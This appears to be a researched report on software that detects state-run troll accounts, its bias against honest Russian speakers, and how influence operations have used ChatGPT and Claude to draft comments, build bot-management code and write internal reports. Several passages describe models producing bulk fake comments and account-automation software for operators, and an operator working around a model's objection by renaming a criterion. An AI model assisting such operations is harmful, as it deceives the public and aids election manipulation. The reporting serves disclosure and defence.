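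Comparing trolls with a different set of ordinary users can even reverse a finding. Vesselkov and colleagues report that earlier studies found trolls used fewer words indicating causes than other users did. But Ghanem and colleagues found such words in a slightly larger share of trolls' tweets than of other users' tweets (10.8%, against 10.3%).

Marcellino, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Human–machine detection of online-based malign information*, chose a comparison group that was closer to the trolls in subject matter. In work for Britain's Ministry of Defence, they compared 775 troll accounts with 1.9 million accounts belonging to supporters of Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. Their software measured how people expressed attitudes, for example by complaining or urging others to act, and did not try to identify anyone's first language. It was 87% accurate at separating trolls from real supporters.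 When it also had to tell left from right, it was 71% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

The left-wing trolls imitated their side better than the right-wing trolls did. Marcellino and colleagues think this is because Clinton's supporters wrote like one another, while conservatives varied more and were harder to copy. Trolls on both sides imitated the angriest part of their group. Their writing differed from that of people who shared their supposed politics partly because the trolls complained more.

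### A campaign that keeps changing

TexTrolls trained and tested its software on accounts from the same troll factory. That shows whether software can find other accounts from a known operation, but a platform also needs to detect posts and accounts created later.

In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (2020), Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues tested this on Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns aimed at the United States. They trained their software on one period and tested it on another, month by month. In some tests the software had to find new posts by a known campaign, and in others it had to use trolls from one platform to find trolls on another. The data covered about 8,000 accounts and 7.2 million posts from Twitter and Reddit, according to *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (Princeton School of Public and International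 Affairs, 2020). The ordinary posts used for comparison came from both politically engaged Americans and average users, so the software was less likely to identify trolls just by their interest in politics.

"Content" here meant more than grammar. It included the length and timing of a post and the type of website it linked to. The software also compared each post with what other people were sharing at the time. For example, many Americans link to local news, but they are likely to mention the local mayor, while Russian trolls linked to local news and mentioned Hillary Clinton.

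The researchers ran 463 experiments, and in almost all of them the software could tell troll posts from ordinary ones. Its performance fell for several reasons:

- It got worse the further ahead it had to predict, because the campaigns kept changing.
- Russian trolls were the hardest to find, and Venezuelan ones the easiest because they only retweeted certain people and topics.
- Russian activity became harder to find over the years. Exposure may have forced the trolls to change tactics, but they also seem to have posted less in 2018, which left less to learn from.

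The method also needs recent examples from a campaign that someone has already caught. With those examples, it found accounts that the known operation had never used before, but no fixed set of features worked for every campaign.

In *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues attribute the results to how trolls work. Managers have to teach low-skilled foreign workers what a normal post looks like, and they probably judge everyone by the same performance figures. Both practices make the posts more alike. This fits the St. Petersburg office, where daily instructions set the topics, keywords and minimum length. If this explanation is right, much of what the software detected was a production routine, which would be visible even if every writer wrote perfect English.

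### Honest Russians on Reddit

Crothers and colleagues trained software to recognise troll sentences and then tested it on writing by Russians with no connection to a troll factory, a test that was missing from TexTrolls.

The troll sentences came from comments by the 944 accounts on Reddit's list, and the ordinary ones from randomly chosen Reddit comments. BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, turned each sentence into a list of 768 numbers that reflect its wording, grammar and meaning. A simple classifier then learned which lists tended to come from trolls. The training data was half troll sentences and half ordinary ones, so guessing would have been right half the time. The software classified about 74% of sentences correctly and caught 75% of the troll sentences.

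The main test used Reddit users who had labelled themselves as coming from Russia, either in European forums or in one called AskARussian. They had written nearly 775,000 comments, or 1.9 million sentences. The comparison group had labelled themselves as coming from Australia, Britain, Ireland, New Zealand or the United States. Country labels usually, but not always, match a user's first language. The researchers assumed that nobody in either group was a troll, so they counted every flagged sentence as a false positive.

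They then repeated the experiment after using a program to replace the names of people, places and organisations with labels for their type, so that "Hillary lied about ISIS" would become "PERSON lied about ORG". They also looked separately at sentences containing one of the ten names the trolls had used most, which included "US", "Trump", "Bitcoin", "Hillary" and "Russia".

| Genuine sentences by | Wrongly flagged, names visible | Wrongly flagged, names masked |
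|---|---|---|
| Russian speakers | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| English speakers | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| Russian speakers, using one of the trolls' ten favourite names | 70.1% | 56.6% |
| English speakers, using one of the trolls' ten favourite names | 54.5% | 52.0% |

The software wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of the sentences by Russian speakers who weren't trolls, not far below the 75% it flagged from actual trolls at the Internet Research Agency.

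Masking the names cut the gap between Russian and English speakers from 25 percentage points to fewer than eight, so about 70% of the gap came from names. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. One likely reason names mattered so much is that some of the Russians were writing in a forum called AskARussian, where answers will often include "Russia" and "Russian", both of which were on the trolls' list. The remaining gap could reflect grammar and word choice, but also subject matter that survives the masking. Even among native English speakers, sentences with one of the trolls' favourite names still set off more false alarms after the name was masked, presumably because words such as "vote" and "sanctions" remained.

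In the main test, the software also wrongly flagged 38.8% of the English speakers' sentences. The accuracy figures imply a rate of about 27% for random Reddit users. The English speakers' first language can't explain their higher rate, but the researchers had found them through European forums, so they may have talked about countries and politics more than the average Reddit user does.

*Ethical Detection of Online Influence Campaigns Using Transformer Language Models*, a master's thesis (Crothers, 2020), traces the bias to the choice of training data. If nearly all the troll sentences come from Russian speakers and nearly all the ordinary ones from native English speakers, any sign of Russian helps the software tell them apart, so it can become biased against Russians without anyone programming it to be. One remedy is to include honest second-language writers among the ordinary examples,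 so that a missing article becomes a less reliable sign of a troll. Another is to measure false positives for such writers separately before anyone uses the software.

### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged person is a troll depends on both the software's error rate and how likely the person was to be a troll before being flagged. Bayes' rule combines the two.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a signal appears in operation text as in genuine text. A ratio of 1 means the signal doesn't help distinguish the two. With names visible, the Reddit software flags 75% of troll sentences and 38.8% of sentences by native English speakers, so the ratio is 75 / 38.8, or about 1.9. It flags 63.8% of sentences by Russian speakers, so the ratio for them is 75 / 63.8, or about 1.2.

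By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a commenter is a troll by this ratio. Suppose you start with a probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. If the alternative is an honest English speaker, a flag raises the odds to 1.9 to 99, a probability of about 1.9%. If the alternative is an honest Russian speaker, it raises the odds to 1.2 to 99, a probability of about 1.2%. Neither increase is large enough to justify changing your mind about a stranger.

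Several flags are stronger evidence of trolling than one, but the gain is much smaller for Russian speakers. If the software flagged ten sentences in a row and each flag were independent evidence, the likelihood ratio would be over 700 for English speakers and about 5 for Russian speakers. A 1% suspicion that the writer is a troll would rise to 88% for an English speaker and 5% for a Russian speaker. But a person who drops articles in one sentence will probably drop them in the next, so the flags are not independent and both percentages are too high.

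TexTrolls judged whole accounts, which gave it many more words to analyze, and its signal was far stronger. Its recall of 76% and false positive rate of 0.13% give a likelihood ratio of nearly 600. The table shows what this would mean for a million accounts at different base rates (the share of accounts that belong to an operation).

| Trolls among all accounts | Trolls caught | Ordinary accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are trolls |
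|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 48, as in the test data | 15,900 | 1,270 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,600 | 1,290 | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 760 | 1,300 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76 | 1,300 | 5.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 1,300 | 0.6% |

If one account in 10,000 is a troll, only about 5% of the flagged accounts are trolls. The full set of features would catch about 86 of every 100 trolls instead of 76, but it would also flag slightly more ordinary accounts, so the share of trolls among flagged accounts would stay at about 5%.

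Ghanem and colleagues' data was 2% trolls and 98% ordinary users, a mixture they described as realistic but which had far too many trolls to represent Twitter as a whole. The platform had more than 300 million monthly users at the time, so 3,841 troll accounts would be about one in 80,000.

Trolls can make up a much larger share of the accounts in a discussion that an operation has targeted. When Cyber Front Z sent its staff to a post by Finland's defence minister, they made up about 8% of the accounts that commented. With the error rates from TexTrolls, 98% of the accounts flagged there would be trolls. But most of the other commenters came from Ukraine, and software trained to tell trolls from Americans would probably make many more mistakes with Ukrainians.

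The same problem applies to the accuracy figure from Marcellino and colleagues. If the software wrongly flagged 13% of real supporters, it would flag almost 250,000 of the 1.9 million in the study while catching about 670 trolls.

Alizadeh and colleagues hoped for a public report, like a weather report, on how much foreign campaigning was going on and what it was about. Such a report would not accuse individuals, but it would still need a very precise false positive rate. With the error rates from TexTrolls and a million accounts, a rise from 50 trolls to 150 would add 76 flags, while a rise in the false positive rate from 0.13% to 0.14% would add 100. A change in what Americans were discussing might therefore appear in the report as a Russian campaign.

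### The fairness objection

Yasha Levine objected to Ben Nimmo's guide to Russian trolls on the grounds that immigrants make the same mistakes. RT, which had an obvious interest in discrediting the guide, quoted his objection. The Reddit experiment, published a year after the guide, showed that Levine's worry was justified for software, whether or not it was fair to Nimmo.

Nimmo's guide for DFRLab checked an account's political opinions as well as its language, in line with the usual reply that language is only one clue among several. RT's better argument was that this second clue did not solve the problem, because an immigrant who wrote imperfect English and disliked Western foreign policy would match both.

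That argument has some force, because the two clues are not independent. Suppose that missing articles are 20 times as common among trolls as among Americans in general, and that the same is true of pro-Kremlin opinions (both figures are invented). Multiplying them gives a likelihood ratio of 400, which raises the probability that a writer is a troll from one in 10,000 to about 4%. But both clues are probably more common among Russian immigrants than among other Americans. If trolls show each clue only twice as often as immigrants do, the combined ratio is 4, and the probability rises to just 0.04%. Extra clues protect honest immigrants best when Russians are no more likely than other people to show them, as with a profile photo stolen from a stranger.

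A low average error rate can also hide the problem. In another invented example, one account in 200 belongs to an honest Russian speaker who writes in English. The software flags 10% of these accounts but only 0.13% of everyone else's. Among a million accounts, it would wrongly flag 500 Russian speakers and about 1,300 others. The overall false positive rate would be below 0.2%, but the Russian speakers, who make up 0.5% of users, would account for more than a quarter of those wrongly flagged.

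The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. It is small if an investigator spends five minutes on the account and moves on, but if the platform deletes the account automatically, it silences an immigrant for making second-language mistakes. The risk is greatest for immigrants who write about politics.

Crothers therefore tried a method that leaves the judgement to a human analyst. His software turned the titles of each user's Reddit posts into numbers, averaged them and plotted the users on a map, with similar posters close together. He tested it on Canadian forums in 2019, the year of a federal election, and Reddit later removed several of the accounts that had looked suspicious. He acknowledges that bias can remain even with human oversight. That could happen here, because he expected trolls to appear close together partly due to their shared linguistic background, which honest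 Russians also have.

### After the first studies

In *Framing Influence*, a more recent analysis of the Twitter trolls, Feehan (2026) is pessimistic about detecting them from text alone. Feehan trained software to sort American accounts into politicians, politically engaged users and random users by their moral, emotional and partisan language. The software then classified 3,168 Russian troll accounts, labelling about 55% as random users, 43% as engaged users and only 2% as politicians.

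Feehan then asked what would happen if a platform used these scores to catch trolls. A threshold low enough to catch 70% to 90% of the Russian accounts by their "political style" would also flag nearly all the politicians and engaged users, and more than 70% of the random users. Even if 1% of all accounts were Russian, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would be.

That last result means a platform would do at least as well by picking accounts at random. The rarity of trolls can't fully explain this, because a useful signal would raise the share of trolls among flagged accounts above the base rate, however low that rate was. The scores failed because Feehan's software was trained only to tell different kinds of Americans apart, not to tell trolls from Americans. The study is good evidence that the trolls' moral and political vocabulary blended in with that of ordinary users. It is weaker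 evidence against software such as TexTrolls, which was trained on trolls and used grammar. Feehan recommends using such scores, together with other evidence, to decide which accounts to examine more closely, but not to remove anyone.

Other researchers have tried to depend less on the quirks of a single campaign. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023), in *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, trained and tested their software on Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations, using connections between accounts as well as content. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* relies on behaviour instead of language.

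Crothers and colleagues warned in 2019 that troll factories might recruit native speakers or use text generators such as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The Ghanaian operation began hiring English speakers that year, and text generators have since become far better. *Beyond content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) calls detection from content "increasingly brittle", partly because language models now produce convincing text. This could make the fairness problem worse. If operators have a model correct their English while many immigrants still write their own, software trained on old troll comments will miss the trolls and keep flagging the immigrants.

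## What language models take over from paid writers

Commenters at the Internet Research Agency spent most of their 12-hour shifts typing comments, which a language model can write for a fraction of a cent each. The employer's savings depend mainly on how long it takes someone to check the drafts and how many are worth posting.

### Musser's cost model

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses five numbers to compare having a person write a short post with having a model draft it and a person approve it, perhaps after a light edit.

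| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a person can prompt for and check a draft than write a post | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of running the model for one draft | 0.06 to 2.4 cents |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable | Anything from 0 to 1 |

A post written by hand costs w / L. A reviewer gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w / (αL) in wages, plus IC for the model. Dividing by p adds the cost of the rejected drafts to the usable ones. The model therefore saves money when

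(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

Running the model costs very little compared with wages, so this is roughly α > 1/p. If checking is four times as fast as writing, the model saves money once more than one draft in four is usable.

Nobody outside the operations knows the true values, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. A handwritten post cost 44 cents on average. Using the model cost the same as writing by hand when, on average, 25% of its drafts were usable, and this break-even point lay between 12% and 51% in 95% of the combinations. If 75% of drafts were usable, the cost per post fell by just over two-thirds. That would save about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

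The wages and quotas came almost entirely from Russian operations, including Cyber Front Z, which Fontanka reported on. The speed-up, α, is less certain because nobody had timed propagandists at work, so Musser took its range from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code. The speed-up accounts for most of the uncertainty in the break-even point.

Musser also asked whether AI companies could cancel out the savings by banning operators. After each ban, an operator needs perhaps half an hour to two hours of staff time to get back in. If the only alternative were writing by hand, a company would have to catch about one draft in 25 to make a good model not worth using. But operators can also download an open-weight model and run it without its developer seeing what they do. If that model is 90% as good, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts,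 or 2.5 cents each.

Training a new model just for propaganda makes little sense even for a government. In one of Musser's scenarios, it costs less than adapting an existing open-weight model only above about 410 million posts. The Chinese government may fabricate that many in a year, but the writers are spread across many offices, and no single office would recover the cost.

### From 47 cents to 10

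A writer who earns $700 a month for 15 shifts of 100 comments produces 1,500 comments at about 47 cents each. If the employer instead paid someone the same wage to check 1,000 drafts a shift and keep half of them, checking would cost 4.67 cents a draft. Generating a 40-token comment with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time of Musser's study, cost about 0.24 cents.

cost per usable comment = (generation + review) / share usable = (0.24 + 4.67) / 0.5 ≈ 9.8 cents

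The result changes a lot with the reviewer's speed and standards, and hardly at all with the price of the model.

| Method | Drafts checked per shift | Share kept | Cost per usable comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | – | – | 46.7 cents |
| Model and reviewer | 1,000 | 50% | 9.8 cents |
| The same, with a free model | 1,000 | 50% | 9.3 cents |
| Slow reviewer | 200 | 50% | 47.1 cents |
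| Fussy reviewer | 1,000 | 10% | 49.1 cents |
| No reviewer | – | 100% | 0.24 cents |

Model prices have fallen far since 2023, but even a free model would save this employer only another half a cent per comment. Better models matter more than cheaper ones because the reviewer discards fewer comments.

The price of a model matters much more to an operator who posts its output without reading it. The Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor behind Doppelgänger, claimed to produce about 280,000 comments a day in early 2024. Generating that many comments at GPT-4's 2023 price would have cost about $670 a day, and it would cost far less now. Musser thought most campaigns would still want a person to check the drafts, but that full automation might already work where the aim was distraction and no single post had to be good.

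A reviewer who checks 1,000 drafts in 12 hours has 43 seconds for each. That is about five times as fast as a writer at Cyber Front Z, who had about three and a half minutes per comment, and about 28 times as fast as a careful writer who spends 20 minutes on one. A model therefore saves more time for employers who want careful comments than for those who never cared about quality, provided its drafts are good enough to replace a careful writer's.

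The cost model leaves out the expense of getting comments seen. Musser notes that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If accounts and posting added 20 cents to every comment (an invented figure), using a language model would cut the total from about 67 cents to 30, a saving of 55%, compared with 79% on the writing alone.

### Comments by the batch

AI companies' reports on banned accounts show what real operators ask for. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users in both groups wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and hid their location with VPNs.

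OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private technology company working for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for short comments, in English and Chinese, in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. One assignment started from a regional American newspaper's report on a capacity auction, in which a power grid operator pays suppliers to have electricity available in future. The group wanted comments and comic strips that blamed rising prices on data centres and AI, and said that ordinary households would end up paying. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results next to links to genuine news stories. The operators chose the angle and took the facts from American journalists, and ChatGPT supplied the English and the pictures.

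The same team also targeted Chinese people abroad. It asked for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", but the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The team also asked for messages to a YouTuber, urging a former Chinese police officer in the United States to talk about the failures of American policy. The supposed senders were Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. A troll factory would once have needed writers to imitate them.

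The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", used terms typical of China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for. One user described the accounts it ran as a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The operators often ordered comments in bulk, specifying the number, a short character limit and a colloquial tone. Some comments were in English and attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Others were in Chinese, and the group also asked for material in Italian and Japanese. It specified that its cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping.

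These orders look a lot like the daily instructions at the Internet Research Agency, except that they went to ChatGPT and set a maximum length instead of a minimum.

Neither campaign found much of an audience. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified from "Tech and Tariffs" got little or no visible reaction, and OpenAI put that activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale.

Doppelgänger had used ChatGPT for comments two years earlier. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes four groups of accounts that worked differently enough to look like separate teams. One group produced short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and the meme-sharing site 9GAG. Its 9GAG accounts, which typically had pictures of celebrities or cats, put the comments above old memes and unrelated videos. Three to five other accounts then replied to each post with something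 like "hahaha" or "lol". The replying accounts never engaged with anything else, and most had been created on the same day.

Other users called the campaign's accounts bots. A typical post got five to ten upvotes, mostly from those accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. One post combined a comment about Ukraine with a video about Gaza and appeared in the channel for motor vehicles, which would have looked unnatural however well it was worded.

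One prompt can also produce posts that seem to come from several people who agree. In February 2026, OpenAI described an operation it called "Fish Food", run through accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The operation's main user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, none of which declared a connection to Rybar. Another batch appeared as four Telegram posts from four different accounts, and the second post quoted the first while the fourth quoted the third. The Internet Research Agency had needed a team of three to stage a conversation like that.

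The seventh tweet is a rare hint about p, the share of drafts that an operator can use. If the user rejected it, six of the seven drafts (86%) were usable, well above Musser's break-even point. But the tweet may have appeared somewhere that OpenAI didn't look, and a single batch is very little evidence.

### Translation, code and paperwork

Some operators already have writers and use the model as a translator or copy editor. Doppelgänger's second team used it to translate what seem to have been original Russian articles into English and French. The third team used it to write and correct articles in French, and the fourth to turn material from one of the operation's German websites into short Facebook posts. In these cases, a person might still decide what to say in the language they know best, and the model replaces a colleague who writes French.

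Language models can also translate messages between staff who don't share a language. OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025) describes accounts, apparently from Russia, that posted German comments supporting the far-right party AfD. The operators also used ChatGPT to translate short, chatty messages from Russian into German. Some of these seemed to be about when to post, and others about payments. The operators may therefore have had German-speaking helpers, although OpenAI did not identify any.

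The "Data Center Bandwagon" team asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to accounts and manage activity on several platforms. Such code can save more labour than having the model draft comments, because somebody otherwise has to post each comment from the right account. The team also gave ChatGPT routine jobs, such as extracting usernames from a text, adding web links and tidying data for spreadsheets.

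Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more ambitious system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced it to a technology company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation in Malaysia. The company used Claude to build software that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts, made new ones behave normally for a while before using them, and counted the likes and views they generated. One request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The software could presumably meet such a quota without anyone writing posts.

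Reports to superiors are among the things influence operations most often ask language models to write. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team had ChatGPT write and polish reports on its own work. One report explained how to create believable, everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and hide the connections between accounts from the platform.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", whose operators used the company's models mainly to write reports to an unknown superior about their activities in Latin America. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use the models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators of "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian campaign disclosed at the same time, also used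 the models to draft internal reports.

If sponsors judge operations largely by what the operators tell them, an operator with limited time to use ChatGPT might sensibly use it for the report to the sponsor.

Models can also do some of the supervisor's work. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator ran a daily propaganda operation through a local radio station. Anthropic found that the operator had used Claude to write job descriptions, employment contracts and a three-strike dismissal process. The operator then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave that criterion a neutral name and kept it.

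A model can read every comment from a shift for very little money, which could eventually weaken one of the main reasons for careless writing. But so far the Central African case is a single example, and its manager was checking for loyalty as well as quality.

### What people still do

People still choose the themes and decide what is good enough. In "No Bell", a probably Russian operation aimed at Africa, OpenAI saw a user paste in Russian-language instructions from a manager, including edits and detailed comments on particular articles that ChatGPT had drafted.

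The Internet Research Agency gave its writers new instructions every day, but some operators now write their instructions once and reuse them. Anthropic found lists of banned words and approved sources, as well as files of political guidance that operators had used almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. A model can apply the same file to each day's news, so the person who writes the file has more influence over the comments than any individual prompter.

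Distribution is the hardest work to hand over to language models. Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said in 2024 that the operations it had disrupted were mixing human and AI writing rather than simply switching to AI. Models helped with volume and translation, he told Michigan Public (2024), but an operation without a credible way to reach people was "going to struggle". The "Fish Food" tweets support this, because their views seemed to depend on each account's follower count.

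A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded in one update that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. A model could have helped the unit write another 50,000 posts, but that would not have given it more followers.

"Dark Clark" relied heavily on people. Its front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre's supposed leader, Mia Clark, was invented, but it had real employees in the region. They wrote much of what the centre published, and apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing that Russians were in charge (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI inferred that the Russians controlled the centre partly from the Russians' reports,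 which discussed employees' wages and whom to hire or fire.

The material generated with ChatGPT for the campaign itself included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category Five of the Breakout Scale and the Iranian one in Category Four.

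The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors, and generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments drew few likes or replies, while one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. NPR reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern across the campaigns it examined, with planted media stories apparently reaching more people than fake accounts did. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, except that they "used AI to make some of the workflows easier".

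The operation that came closest to a troll factory without writers was commercial. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency's software sent Claude requests with a fixed format and exact character limits, and the sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. More than 250 fake commenting accounts on X helped spread them. For some articles, Claude had rewritten real news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found no evidence that a government was directing the work, and most of the content it identified got little reaction, so it put the network in Category Two.

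### Fewer writers or a bigger quota?

In the worked example, one reviewer produces 500 usable comments a shift, the same number as five writers. The employer can dismiss four of the writers and post as much as before, or keep all five and post five times as much.

A contractor that reports the number of comments to a sponsor has good reason to use a language model to produce more of them, at least until it runs out of accounts. An employer that pays wages out of a fixed fee has more reason to use the model to cut staff. Some employers may not want either. Musser points out that a government department whose standing depends on the size of its staff could lose by saving labour. Propagandists may also stick with what already works. Analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes long before such images became common, and Musser suspects that ease of use matters more to operators than what the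 technology can do.

The documented cases mostly show people working with models. The Rudnev campaign in Argentina used ChatGPT to write comments but still had a daily quota for each fake account. The Chinese police user claimed that 300 operators worked in one province and described experiments with AI models run on local computers. That many staff would be hard to explain if the models had taken over most of the work.

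Some of the new prompters are probably ordinary marketing staff, who may treat an influence operation as just another order for short texts. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes an operation that looked like the work of a Russian marketing company. The operation used ChatGPT to write negative comments about the Paris Olympics, as well as a welcome page for a renovation company in St. Petersburg and polite replies to customer reviews. The customers had no apparent connection to the political work.

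The evidence of labour saving is better at Russian state media outlets, which already have an audience. Anthropic found individual staff and contractors using Claude to produce articles, captions and scripts on a scale that would normally take an editorial team. But it could not tell what share of the outlets' output came from Claude, and it did not report that anyone lost their job.

On this evidence, low-paid writers have more often moved to prompting models, with a quota to meet, than lost their jobs. This conclusion is tentative because no published case gives the size of an operation's staff before and after it adopted a model. The new job has much the same incentives as the old one. A reviewer whose pay depends on the number of approved drafts has no reason to reject any. If the reviewer in the example approved every draft, the cost would fall to 4.9 cents a comment, which would look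 like an improvement in the employer's figures.

### What the AI companies can see

Nearly all these cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company sees only what people do with its own models. If a user writes comments with one company's model and reports with another's, neither company will see both kinds of work. "Dark Clark" may therefore have produced its campaign material with its own staff, with another company's model or with a model on its own computers, and OpenAI can't tell which from its records.

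Operators move between models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the marketing company came back after its ban and tried to make videos with other companies' tools. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. That probably makes elaborate systems look more common than they are, since simple uses, such as an employee asking for 50 comments about tariffs, are less likely to be published. The operators who got caught may also be less careful than those who didn't. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself, so the company has an interest in the subject, though it rated the campaigns' impact very low.

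A company can monitor the right user and still not see the posts being written. In October 2025, the Chinese police user asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The campaign had gone ahead, and the posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models.

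## Whether the writing improves once models are used

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected language models to make propagandists' messages more credible and persuasive, and their operations harder to discover. According to CyberScoop, nobody at the time knew of an influence operation that had used a language model. The researchers had discussed the question with 30 experts at a workshop in 2021.

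Someone posing as an ordinary American has to know how Americans talk, and some earlier operations were exposed because a persona's slang didn't quite fit. A model trained on huge amounts of American writing can supply the right slang to an operator who has never heard it. It can also word the same opinion differently for each account, even if an operator has 50 of them. Many operators had pasted one text into all their accounts, which let platforms find the accounts by searching for duplicates.

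The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, invented journalists who plagiarised each other's long articles. An editor who received one of these articles asked about the plagiarism, got an odd answer and began to investigate. A model that writes an article in seconds removes the temptation to plagiarise. It also removes the need to hire freelancers, who can become suspicious of their employer.

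To show what was already possible, the forecasters set a real tweet beside a generated one. The real one was the most retweeted tweet from the Internet Research Agency's Ghanaian operation, and it contained the line "We're nor safe in our own homes!" The model's tweet about the same video had no such slip. (The slip evidently didn't stop people from sharing the original.)

Goldstein and colleagues noted that the models of 2022 repeated themselves, became incoherent in long texts and had no information about events after their training. The forecasters were highly confident that models would be useful to influence operations, but less confident about how operators would use them.

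"Better writing" can mean that the text has fewer errors, persuades more of its readers, or reaches more people. A text can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. For example, a comment may have no errors but convince nobody, or be convincing but go unread because it was posted in a channel with no followers.

### Fewer errors, with exceptions

The claim about errors has the most support. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) covers five operations: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one run by an Israeli company. OpenAI concluded that all five had produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. Nobody saw what the operators would have written without help, but OpenAI could read what they typed into its models, so it was in a better position to judge than most.

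One of the five was Bad Grammar, a Russian Telegram operation named for its ungrammatical English. Its operators used a model to debug code that posted to Telegram automatically. They then generated replies to particular posts and published them through at least a dozen accounts. OpenAI matched published comments to texts from its models, so a model certainly wrote some of them. OpenAI did not say who wrote the ungrammatical ones. The operators may have edited the model's drafts or typed some comments themselves, and a model can also write bad English if asked to.

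Whatever the cause, nobody in the operation noticed the mistakes or cared enough to fix them. The operators showed poor judgement in other ways too. One of the channels they replied to most often was presented as being run by a conservative American veteran, but Meta had reported months earlier that it came from Iran. They also used the model to write what seem to have been private messages to a cryptocurrency scammer.

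In *Cheap Tricks*, written for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) concluded from nine cases that researchers had largely overstated how sophisticated AI would make influence operations. They wrote that AI had made the operations less polished.

| Operation | What it used AI for | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelgänger (Russia) | Content for copies of real news sites, such as Fox News | Little engagement outside pro-Kremlin circles |
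| CopyCop (Russia) | Rewriting and translating news for invented local outlets | Near-identical headlines, prompts left in articles |
| Spamouflage (China) | Profile pictures and news presenters | Lips out of step with the sound, scripts full of grammatical errors |
| Falsos Amigos (very likely China) | Summaries and translations of Chinese state television's articles | Flowery prose, many emojis, the broadcaster's logo left on pictures |
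| Shadow Play (pro-China) | Voice-overs and pictures for more than 4,500 videos | Few comments, many of them probably fake |
| Sneer Review (probably China) | Short posts and replies to them | The same campaigns every week, sometimes with the same comments |
| Operation Overload (pro-Russia) | Fake voices of officials, and a film with a fake Tom Cruise | Poor voice-overs |
| Operation Undercut (pro-Russia) | Cartoons and videos attacking Moldova's president | Almost no reach |
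| Pro-India channels | Fake speeches by celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey | Voices unlike the real ones |

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy call these nine a "representative sample" of documented operations, but they don't explain how they drew it. The cases come in three groups of three, illustrating impersonation, mass production and low-quality content, so they look more like chosen examples than a sample. All nine operations had also already been exposed, which favours clumsy ones. The cases are good evidence that many operators use AI carelessly, but they don't show how polished the average AI-assisted operation is.

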